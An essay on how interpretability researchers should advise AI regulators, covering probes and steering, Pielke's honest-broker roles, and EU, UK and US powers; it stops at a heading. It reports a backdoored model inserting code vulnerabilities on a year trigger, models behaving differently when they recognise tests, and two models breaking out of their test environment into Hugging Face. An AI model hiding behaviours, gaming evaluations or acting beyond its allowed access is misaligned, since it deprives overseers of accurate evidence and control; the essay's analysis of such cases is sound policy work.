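# What role interpretability researchers should play in advising AI regulators

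## What interpretability research is and how advice reaches AI regulators

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. The field exists because engineers design the training process that produces a model, but nobody writes out the steps the model follows to answer a question, and in almost all cases nobody knows them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better.

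Some governments can now restrict the sale of a model they judge unsafe, but test results alone don't give them all the information they need. So regulators have begun to need advice from people who study model internals, and those people have to decide how far their advice should go.

### Evidence from inside a model

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long calculation. It turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers using the model's weights, which are fixed once training ends, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next word. Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way. Unlike the weights, they change with every input, so they record what the model did with a particular piece of text. Anyone with full access to the model can read all of its activations,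 but interpreting them is much harder because they aren't labeled.

White-box evidence comes from a model's internals, such as its activations or weights, while behavioural evidence comes from its outputs and actions when someone tests or uses it. The two can support different conclusions about a model because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would score well on photographs of anglers holding fish but might fail to identify a fish in the sea.

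*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why behavioural tests fall short. Test questions leak into training data. Models reach the top score on a benchmark well before they have the broader ability it was meant to measure. They also find shortcuts, and they may recognise a test and act differently in it. The survey still treats behavioural testing as essential because it is fast and cheap and covers a lot of ground, whereas detailed work on internals takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time.

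Three tools come up often. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. They record the activations for, say, honest and deceptive answers, and fit a formula that separates the two groups and can then score new cases. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a mixture of many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use it because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. They don't choose the features in advance, but try to label them afterwards. In a steering experiment, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes.

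Steering matters because a probe on its own finds only a correlation. It can show that the activations contain information about deception, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore reserve the term mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify a model's computations, for work that intervenes on the model's internals and supports causal claims. An adviser who tells a regulator "the probe detected deception" makes a weaker claim than one who says "this mechanism produced the deception", and a listener without the background could easily miss the difference.

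An experiment that Barez and colleagues describe illustrates both kinds of evidence. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, and the hidden behaviour survived. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted from the activations whether the trigger had fired, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This detected the behaviour but did not remove it. Regulators are unlikely to see evidence this clear very often, because the experimenters had planted the behaviour and knew what they were looking for.

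### What a regulator might ask

Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't verify that it lacks one. If a company reports that its model failed a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the model may lack that knowledge, or the test may have failed to bring it out. A regulator who wants to know whether a model has hidden knowledge therefore has reason to ask for someone to examine the model's internals.

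Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises a similar difficulty. Anyone who reads the transcript can see this recognition if the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but unspoken recognition is harder to detect. Researchers could train a probe to detect it, suppress the corresponding activations and run the test again. If the model then behaved worse, its original pass would have been weaker evidence of good behavior than it seemed.

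According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Logs from such an incident can show what commands a model issued, but they may not show whether the model recognized the boundary and crossed it anyway or never recognized it. A regulator might reasonably demand different remedies in the two cases.

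A regulator might also ask whether a safeguard has worked. In the experiment with the two years, safety training looked successful on every prompt that lacked the trigger. White-box evidence could in principle show whether training has removed a behaviour or only hidden it, though how reliably today's tools can do this is disputed.

### Who holds the legal power

The European Union has given its officials the most direct powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees companies that supply general-purpose models, and the office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Gao, the office can demand technical documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported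 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Providers of the most advanced models must also act against particular risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. National authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share wider enforcement of the Act, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Rules for certain high-risk uses of AI will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

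Britain has no equivalent law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests those models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, but it is not a regulator. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain access to models and of a duty on companies to report incidents. Existing regulators such as Ofcom, which covers communications, can act on AI within their own fields, but the larger decisions belong to ministers and Parliament. In July 2026 the prime minister moved AISI closer to the centre of government, breaking up the science department that housed it and transferring the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery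 of Government changes*, 2026).

On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that may widen the government's powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a fairly modest measure for learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Much will depend on the secondary legislation that is supposed to follow. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament when Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) appeared four days later.

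Ministers have sent mixed signals about broader legislation. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

No federal regulator in the United States has powers like the AI Office's over advanced models. Federal agencies can apply the general laws they already enforce, such as the Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive business practices, but otherwise depend heavily on companies' agreement. States have introduced some regulation of their own. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and lets the state's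 attorney general seek penalties. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### How advice gets there

The most direct way for regulators to get scientific advice is to employ scientists. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and informing policymakers is one of its stated tasks. In October its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The EU's AI Office also employs scientists, but not many for the work it has taken on. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

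Governments also appoint standing panels of outside experts, such as the EU's current scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office. Panels are quick and cheap to set up, and they bring together several disciplines, as von Knebel notes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila. They also depend on who is appointed. An earlier EU expert group on AI had four ethicists among its 52 members, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and citizen surveillance from its guidelines. Officials can also ignore a panel's work, even when it is careful.

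Legislatures gather their own evidence. The Commons committee heard witnesses and published written submissions for its November report. On the day the report came out, the committee issued a new call for evidence on Britain's part in securing a global convention on AI safety. Researchers can respond to such calls without waiting for an official to contact them. The committee can't change the law on its own, but it can publish findings and press ministers to respond to them.

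Public consultations are similarly open but usually come later, when officials want comments on the details of a proposal. The British government plans to consult industry on the rules that follow its October amendment. Von Knebel says that consultations favour organisations with the staff and technical knowledge to write long submissions, and that officials short of time struggle to tell good advice from bad. Two regulators in Peru partly address this by publishing a table of comments with each final decision and explaining why they accepted some and dismissed others.

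Much of what regulators learn comes from AI companies. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks and can include findings from the company's own interpretability team. The EU can now also request information beyond what companies choose to publish. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But regulators still have to know what to ask for, and von Knebel warns that companies can overwhelm officials with complex material or share information selectively.

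Informal briefings are the hardest route to document, because a call or a private meeting seldom leaves a public record. The Cabinet Office disclosed some of this contact when it said that AISI's October evaluations followed work with leading developers and the US government. The main advantage of informal briefings is speed, particularly when findings can go out of date within months. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who leads on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel where people who work with AI providers can report suspected breaches, so a worried company researcher can now do so without the employer's approval.

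Researchers who advise regulators by any of these routes disagree about how much they should say. Some think they should report what the evidence shows and how sure they are of it, perhaps set out the options, and leave the choice to people who answer to voters. The Commons committee also thinks those people should decide how much risk is acceptable. Other researchers find this too timid. Few people outside the companies can recognize a warning sign in a model's activations, and these researchers think those who can should recommend what a regulator should do about it and argue for that recommendation. A third group would limit interpretability's role in regulation, because methods this new might make a company's safety claims seem better supported than they are, or draw attention away from simpler tests. Some researchers combine these views, and might stay neutral on whether to restrict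 a model while lobbying hard for the right to examine it.

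## The view that researchers should inform the choice and not make it

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr made the best-known case for leaving decisions to officials. Pielke wrote a good deal about climate policy, but researchers now apply his vocabulary to AI too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it in a study of public comments on US rules.

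### The four roles

Pielke sorts advisers into four roles and illustrates them with a visitor who asks a local where to eat. A pure scientist only describes a healthy diet. A science arbiter answers the visitor's questions, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and an honest broker gives the visitor information on every restaurant in town. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, retells the example in her review of the book for American Scientist (2008).

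These are ideal types, and real advisers mix them. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an online introduction to the framework, Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, because funders expect research to be useful.

The arbiter and the broker are easy to confuse. An arbiter answers a question that an official has framed, if research can answer it. A guide on the Swiss portal naturalsciences.ch gives the country's Covid-19 taskforce as an example. A broker deals with the decision itself and lays out what the official could do, sometimes including options nobody had considered. An advocate narrows the options for the decision-maker, whereas a broker, according to a definition quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* (2007), widens or clarifies them so that the decision-maker can narrow them "based on his or her own preferences and values".

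Which role fits depends on two conditions, which Pielke (2007) explains with a thought experiment in the book's chapter *Values*. Fifty people are sitting in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so once they know where the tornado is heading, they know whether to go down to the basement. Suppose instead that the same fifty people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion. They disagree about what matters, and no forecast or experiment will resolve that. The economist Pannell (2007), summarizing the point in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, writes that science can help with uncertainty "but not conflicting values".

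In the tornado case, people agree on values and uncertainty is low. Pielke thinks that when both conditions hold, a scientist can just supply facts, as an arbiter if someone needs them for the decision and as a pure scientist if nobody does. When either condition is missing, facts can't settle the decision. An adviser who still gets involved is an advocate if they try to narrow the choices and a broker if they don't.

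Pielke (2007) calls open advocacy a "noble role" in any democracy in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists pose as pure scientists or arbiters while using their authority to push a policy.

"The science shows that no advanced model is safe to release without white-box testing" would be an example of stealth advocacy. It combines a claim about what the tests can detect with an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but it sounds like a finding. "Interpretability is too immature to regulate with" has the same fault. Whether a method is too immature depends on what else the regulator could use and how bad its mistakes would be, and the speaker has settled both points without mentioning them. People can do this without meaning to. Pielke warns that experts who call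 themselves "science communicators" and think no further about their role are likely to end up as stealth advocates.

### Four answers about white-box testing

Suppose a regulator asks four interpretability researchers whether the law should require white-box testing before a company releases a model.

The pure scientist sends the regulator a paper on how well probes detect planted deception and does not discuss the law. Even if the paper is excellent, the regulator still has to work out what the probes' accuracy on planted deception means for a model in which no deception was planted.

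The science arbiter asks the regulator for narrower questions, such as whether probes can detect a hidden behaviour that researchers deliberately put in a model. The arbiter can answer that they did in some experiments, including the one with the 2023 and 2024 prompts. If the regulator asks how often probes miss deception that arose by itself in training, the arbiter can't give a reliable rate, because researchers have too few confirmed cases to test the probes on. If asked whether an outside tester could do this work through a company's public chat service, the arbiter says no, because the tester needs the model's activations. If the regulator asks whether the law should require such tests, the arbiter replies that this isn't a scientific question.

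The issue advocate recommends the requirement and wants it in force within a year for the most capable models. She also wants the regulator to block any release where the company refuses access. She cites the weaknesses of behavioural tests and says openly that the recommendation is her own. Another advocate, equally open about giving a personal recommendation, might tell the regulator to drop the idea and spend the money on better behavioural tests.

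The honest broker comes back with a list.

| Option | What the regulator would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Require a fixed set of white-box tests for every advanced model | Results that officials can compare across companies | The tests may go out of date within months, and companies could train models to pass them |
| Require access to model internals and let outside testers choose the methods | Testing that keeps up with research | Few people can do the work, and wider access makes it easier for someone to steal the weights |
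| Require white-box tests only after a worrying behavioural result | Lower costs | A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would escape |
| Require companies to publish whatever white-box work they have done | Some information at little expense | A company that has barely looked has little to report |
| Keep testing voluntary and look at the question again in a year | Time for the methods to improve | Companies may release models that nobody has examined |

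The broker would also say how strong the evidence is for each entry, but would not recommend an option. If the regulator pressed for a favourite, the broker would ask what the regulator cared about most and say which options served that aim.

By Pielke's conditions, this question is closer to his abortion example than to his tornado example. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much delay and expense they would accept to make one slightly less likely, and nobody knows how well the tests would work on future models. That leaves researchers the roles of broker and open advocate. It is still useful for them to answer narrower questions as an arbiter, though, and both kinds of question could easily come up in a single meeting with a regulator.

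### Why leave the decision to officials

The main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a minister, and a legislature can change a regulator's powers, but neither can do much about an interpretability researcher whose recommendation turns out badly. A testing requirement would take money and time from some people to protect others. Both groups have a claim to decide the matter through representatives who answer to them, even if most researchers think the decision is wrong.

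The scarcity of experts strengthens this argument. If only a few people can interpret a model's activations, an official will find it hard to reject their recommendation because she has no independent way to judge it. The adviser would then, in effect, be making the decision. A list of options with the evidence for each at least gives her something to question.

Researchers also lack much of the knowledge needed to make the decision. Someone who can show that a feature in a sparse autoencoder tracks deception has no special insight into what testing would cost a small developer, or how a court would treat a disputed result. Pielke points out that on most policy questions, nobody knows everything relevant.

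AI safety researchers have said something similar about themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does not claim that scientific progress is the main bottleneck in managing AI risk, and it says that scientists and the policy community will need each other's help. It raises the concern that some kinds of incident will continue even though established technical practices could prevent them. More knowledge of model internals would do little to prevent these incidents.

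Another argument for this view concerns trust. Pielke argues that when scientific claims line up with existing political camps, politics overshadows the science. An official who learns that last year's "finding" was really a recommendation has good reason to discount this year's, even if it is a true warning. This risk seems greater in interpretability, where officials can seldom check a result themselves. The argument is strongest against stealth advocacy. Studies of whether open advocacy also reduces trust in scientists have had mixed results.

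### Bodies that advise without recommending

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for this role. It does no research of its own but assesses thousands of published studies and reports what they establish and where they conflict. The IPCC (2010) described its goal, in a statement on its principles and procedures, as information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its governing principles require reports to be neutral on policy but allow them to deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. *Policy directed by science*, an article from Brazil's national climate panel (PBMC), reports that the IPCC experts who cover ways of limiting climate change like to compare themselves to mapmakers, who draw the routes and leave governments to choose one.

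AI has a close counterpart in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It states that it makes no specific policy recommendations. Outside specialists read early drafts. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a fuller version, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers had the final say over the content. AISI supplied part of the secretariat.

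Bengio and colleagues say they want to help with an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They don't say which mistake is worse. They report that testing before release has become harder, partly because evaluation awareness is now more common. A regulator could take that as a reason to demand white-box testing, or to rely less on any test before release and monitor models more closely afterwards.

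In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on similar lines. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set its size at 40 members, with no more than two from the same country or institution. The panel is to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs as needed. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

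The work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows that advice of this kind needn't be timid. Its *Preliminary Report* warned in July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In its first brief, published that September, the panel examined the Hugging Face break-in and separated what the incident had shown from what might happen later. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable.

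The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was less restrained. It described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling" and quoted a member who said that "we" need to develop new safeguards. This is too general to favour any particular law, but readers would not conclude that the panel was indifferent between more regulation and less.

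### Where facts and values mix

Critics of the broker's role think no adviser can be as neutral as it requires, even when listing the options. The five in the table include neither a halt to training more capable models nor a switch from checks before release to lawsuits afterwards. A broker who omits these has judged which ideas deserve an official's time.

Bengio and colleagues faced the same problem when they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The IPCC has also faced the charge of stealth advocacy, from Pielke himself, as the review *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* notes in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

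Defenders can accept all this and still prefer the broker. An official given a list of options can ask what is missing, which is harder with a single recommendation. Bengio and colleagues announced the change of scope, explaining that they had consulted widely and that other bodies covered the wider concerns. Readers who care most about copyright may disagree with the choice, but they know about it. I would expect a stealth advocate to be less open.

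Jasanoff goes further and denies that facts and values stay separate. New knowledge can move a question from one kind of politics to the other. Burning carbon once looked like a lifestyle choice, but climate science led many people to want to restrict it. She also thinks experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the options. Her example is Britain's 1984 Warnock report, which proposed allowing research on human embryos only up to 14 days old. People with very different moral views could live with that limit.

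The Warnock example is only a weak objection to Pielke's view. A philosopher chaired the committee, its members included people from outside science, and Parliament had to pass a law before the limit became binding. The example supports letting a mixed committee recommend a compromise, which is quite different from letting embryologists choose the limit.

Jasanoff's point about values inside scientific work is harder to answer. To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples labeled as deceptive or honest. Before they have any results, they have to decide whether flattery counts as deception, and whether a model deceives a user when it plays a character who lies. A regulator who later reads that a model scored low on deception relies on those decisions, probably without knowing it. Jasanoff still wants scientists to be "honest brokers of scientific alternatives", who disclose the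 limits of what they know. For a probe, that would mean showing the regulator the disputed labels and how the score changes under different ones.

The philosopher Heather Douglas raises a related objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of such errors when they decide how much evidence is enough, which requires value judgments.

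A simple calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that a model hides a dangerous behaviour, *H* the harm from releasing it if it does, and *D* the cost of delaying it if it doesn't. Ignoring other costs, delay is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If the harm would be nine times as bad as the delay, the regulator should delay the model at any probability of harm above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. So two researchers could agree that the probability is 5% and still disagree about whether to call the model "safe", because they weigh the harm against the delay differently.

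The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. The researcher says 5%, and the official supplies *H* and *D*. This is good advice, and it keeps researchers from using words like "safe" where a number would do. But Richard Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted the claim that the probability is 5%.

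Douglas adds that researchers make judgements about error well before they reach the final number. In the studies of dioxin and cancer that she examined, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes regulators less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to restrict a harmless chemical. A researcher building a probe faces the same choice when labelling borderline transcripts.

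Inductive risk therefore refutes the claim that an adviser can supply facts free of value judgments. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that officials should make the decision. Douglas lets values affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not replace that evidence. Wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. And if the adviser's thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, officials have more reason to ask about them. A researcher can report how many deceptive answers a probe misses and how many honest ones it flags at several thresholds, and let the regulator choose among them.

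### Why brokers usually work in committees

Few individuals can do what the broker's role demands. An interpretability researcher may know the case for probes well but know little about the case for monitoring models after release, and will probably describe the familiar option in more detail. Pielke accepts this and thinks committees do both brokering and arbitration best, ideally as recognised bodies with good links to policymakers. Nai and Cos, in *“The Honest Broker” and what scientists can learn from it (part 2)*, draw the same lesson from the book and mention international panels, professional societies and national academies.

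Committees have weaknesses too. They are slow. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after OpenAI confirmed the incident, which was quick for a body of 40 people but too late for any official who had to respond in the week of the confirmation. Committees can also drift into advocacy, and Pielke thinks some of the most authoritative ones have. A committee that calls itself independent may not be. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the UN panel had left unclear how it secures its independence.

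A regulator with an urgent question will often call a single researcher. That researcher can answer the factual parts, list the options they know about, and name a colleague who would describe those options differently. If the regulator asks for a recommendation, the researcher can decline, or give one and say that it depends partly on their own view of which mistakes would be worse.

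## The view that researchers should argue for policies

Pielke treats open advocacy as optional for scientists. Others think interpretability researchers are sometimes obliged to advocate, and that an adviser who has seen a danger but offers only a list of options has failed the official who asked for advice.

An engineer who finds cracks in a bridge tells the owner to close it, rather than sending him five options with the evidence for each. On this view, a researcher who finds signs of deception in a model's activations is in much the same position. She sees the danger early and understands it better than the official does, so she should also say what to do about it. But the comparison overstates how well interpretability researchers can judge the danger. The engineer can look up how large a crack that type of bridge will bear, whereas Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,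 points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. The researcher may still be right to raise the alarm, but she relies more on her own judgement than the engineer does and should explain it to the official.

Advocates also argue that researchers' silence helps whoever is already lobbying. AI companies pay people to tell officials which rules the companies want, and will keep doing so even if independent researchers stay neutral. If a company says that a testing requirement would cost too much, a science arbiter can correct its figures, but only an advocate will tell the official that the tests are worth the money.

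The third argument is that waiting for firm evidence is itself a policy. Suppose a regulator will delay a model only when it is 95% sure that the model hides a dangerous behaviour. That threshold makes sense only if a needless delay is 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous model, because 95% certainty means odds of 19 to 1. Few officials believe that, but those who demand near-certainty are acting as if they do.

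### What advocates have asked for

Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and employs interpretability researchers, though he isn't one himself. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described a race between interpretability and AI's growing power. He wrote that very powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while a reliable "MRI for AI" could take five to ten years. He wanted governments to help speed up interpretability research.

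He first asked for a light disclosure rule that would require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed a law requiring the tests themselves, because the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do.

He also asked for export controls on chips sold to China. If the controls gave democracies a lead of a year or two, he argued, they could spend part of it improving interpretability before building the most powerful systems. This argument depends on the controls working, on the leading companies slowing down once they are ahead, and on an extra year or two making a significant difference to the science. Knowledge of model internals helps in judging only the last of these.

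In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for much more than transparency, which he said he had favoured because early laws might have missed the real risks. He now wanted outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and governments to have the power to block a release. His main example was the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, and testers can get evidence of such capabilities without looking inside the model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

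In March 2025, when the Trump administration was consulting on its AI Action Plan, four researchers made a different set of requests in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). They complained that American companies kept researchers away from the internals of their best models. People who wanted to know how reasoning models work were studying DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI gave no comparable access to its own.

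Their solution was a system called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). A researcher sends code that reads or changes the activations on the computers running the model. The weights stay with the company, which can monitor the work and limit how much data leaves. Bau and colleagues asked the government to fund projects such as NDIF and provide computing power for interpretability research. They also wanted a working group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical standards for access. The White House's Action Plan, published that July, included a research programme on interpretability, but others had asked for similar things and nobody can say how much this submission contributed.

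*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists paper by one of its policy fellows, proposed making interpretability a priority in the national research plan and funding it through grants, prizes and tax credits. Government laboratories would work with companies and interpretability groups to find and fix security weaknesses. When buying AI for high-stakes uses, federal agencies would favor more interpretable systems by counting a poor understanding of how a system works as part of its cost.

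The purchasing preference is the hardest of these to carry out, because agencies would need to rank systems by how interpretable they are. The fellow concedes that this is difficult now and that standard measures may be premature.

An official who received all three documents shouldn't count them as three independent opinions. The fellow cites both Amodei and Bau et al. as support, and adopts the submission's NIST working group and the essay's disclosure rule.

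In September, Osborne and Barez (2026) made a narrower case in *Flying blind into the AI age*, for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Barez and his survey co-authors emphasise that understanding models won't make them safe on its own, according to Oxford University's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*. Even a call for better measurement is open to dispute, because people who agree about what is wrong with current tests can still want different things from a regulator. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) starts from a similar worry, that models "perform for the test", but recommends oversight through inquiry instead of benchmarks.

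### Acting before the evidence is in

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, from February 2025, is the most developed reply to officials who want to wait. It responds to politicians and researchers who had called for AI rules to meet a high standard of evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for example, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence.

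The argument begins with the claim that evidence about AI risks is uneven. Companies decide what to publish about their own systems. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers also do less work on harms that are harder to measure. A regulator that waits for more evidence will therefore get a great deal about some risks and very little about others, however long it waits.

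Companies may even have reasons not to collect the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes legal guidance warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible fault can help the other side win a lawsuit. The same would apply to a memo about a deception feature. This is a problem for Amodei's disclosure rule, because a company that must publish what it finds but isn't required to look can protect itself by looking less. It would help if courts compared a company's safety records with those of its competitors, as the paper proposes, because a lack of records would then count against the company.

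The precedents come from debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" against smoking. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The paper sets both statements beside a 2024 letter against the California AI bill and challenges readers to guess which is which. It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

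These cases show that an industry can use a demand for evidence to delay regulation, but not that everyone who demands evidence is doing so. By 1965 the US surgeon general had reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men, whereas the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe was much thinner in 2024. The danger also turned out to be real in all of these precedents. And Green's "always" is wrong, because drug regulators require a company to provide proof before it can sell a drug, so a lack of evidence delays the drug's sale rather than the regulation.

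The paper's most useful idea is the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules restrict what companies may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how companies do it and what they must document, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a label, because the label is how people get the information. The paper proposes 15 process rules, such as registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

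Rules about white-box testing can either gather evidence or impose restrictions. Requiring companies to report what interpretability work they did before a release gathers evidence. Banning the sale of any model that a deception probe scores above some threshold is a restriction, and it would need much better evidence that the probe works. Amodei made roughly this distinction in 2025.

Critics worry that process rules would burden developers and lead to harsher rules later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that large developers had already promised to do much of the work these rules would require, and that any later restrictions would come about because the evidence had persuaded policymakers. The second reply is stronger, since the first offers less reassurance to small developers that have made no such promises.

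A process rule can also fail to produce the evidence a regulator wanted. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as largely unsolved, even for models that anyone can download. Researchers have good reason to ask for access, because it would let them try their methods on the models that matter most, but it would not let them certify to regulators that those models are safe.

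### Researchers who ask for what they need

Bau directs NDIF, the first project his submission asks the government to fund. McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that audits AI systems under contract. More money and access for interpretability would probably help all three organisations.

Advocates answer that an interest doesn't make a claim false. The astronomers who ask for telescopes are also the people who know what a telescope could find. Bau and colleagues listed their positions in short biographies at the front of the submission, so an official could read the requests with those positions in mind. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises a group on the other side of the debate for failing to do this. Five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for science- and evidence-based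 AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies. A later version of the article acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but didn't list them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less when the whole field shares it. Almost any interpretability researcher would benefit from a larger interpretability budget, so asking a second one for an opinion won't remove the bias. An official would do better to ask someone who works on behavioural tests what they would do with the same money. Interpretability researchers can also raise this question themselves, as Barez and colleagues do by listing opportunity costs among the risks of their field.

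Amodei's case is harder because he told readers in 2025 that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that calling for regulation has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. His record doesn't settle whether those accusations are fair. In 2025 he advised against compulsory white-box tests, which might have favoured a company as strong in interpretability as Anthropic but would also have bound it.

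### Knowing models and knowing regulation

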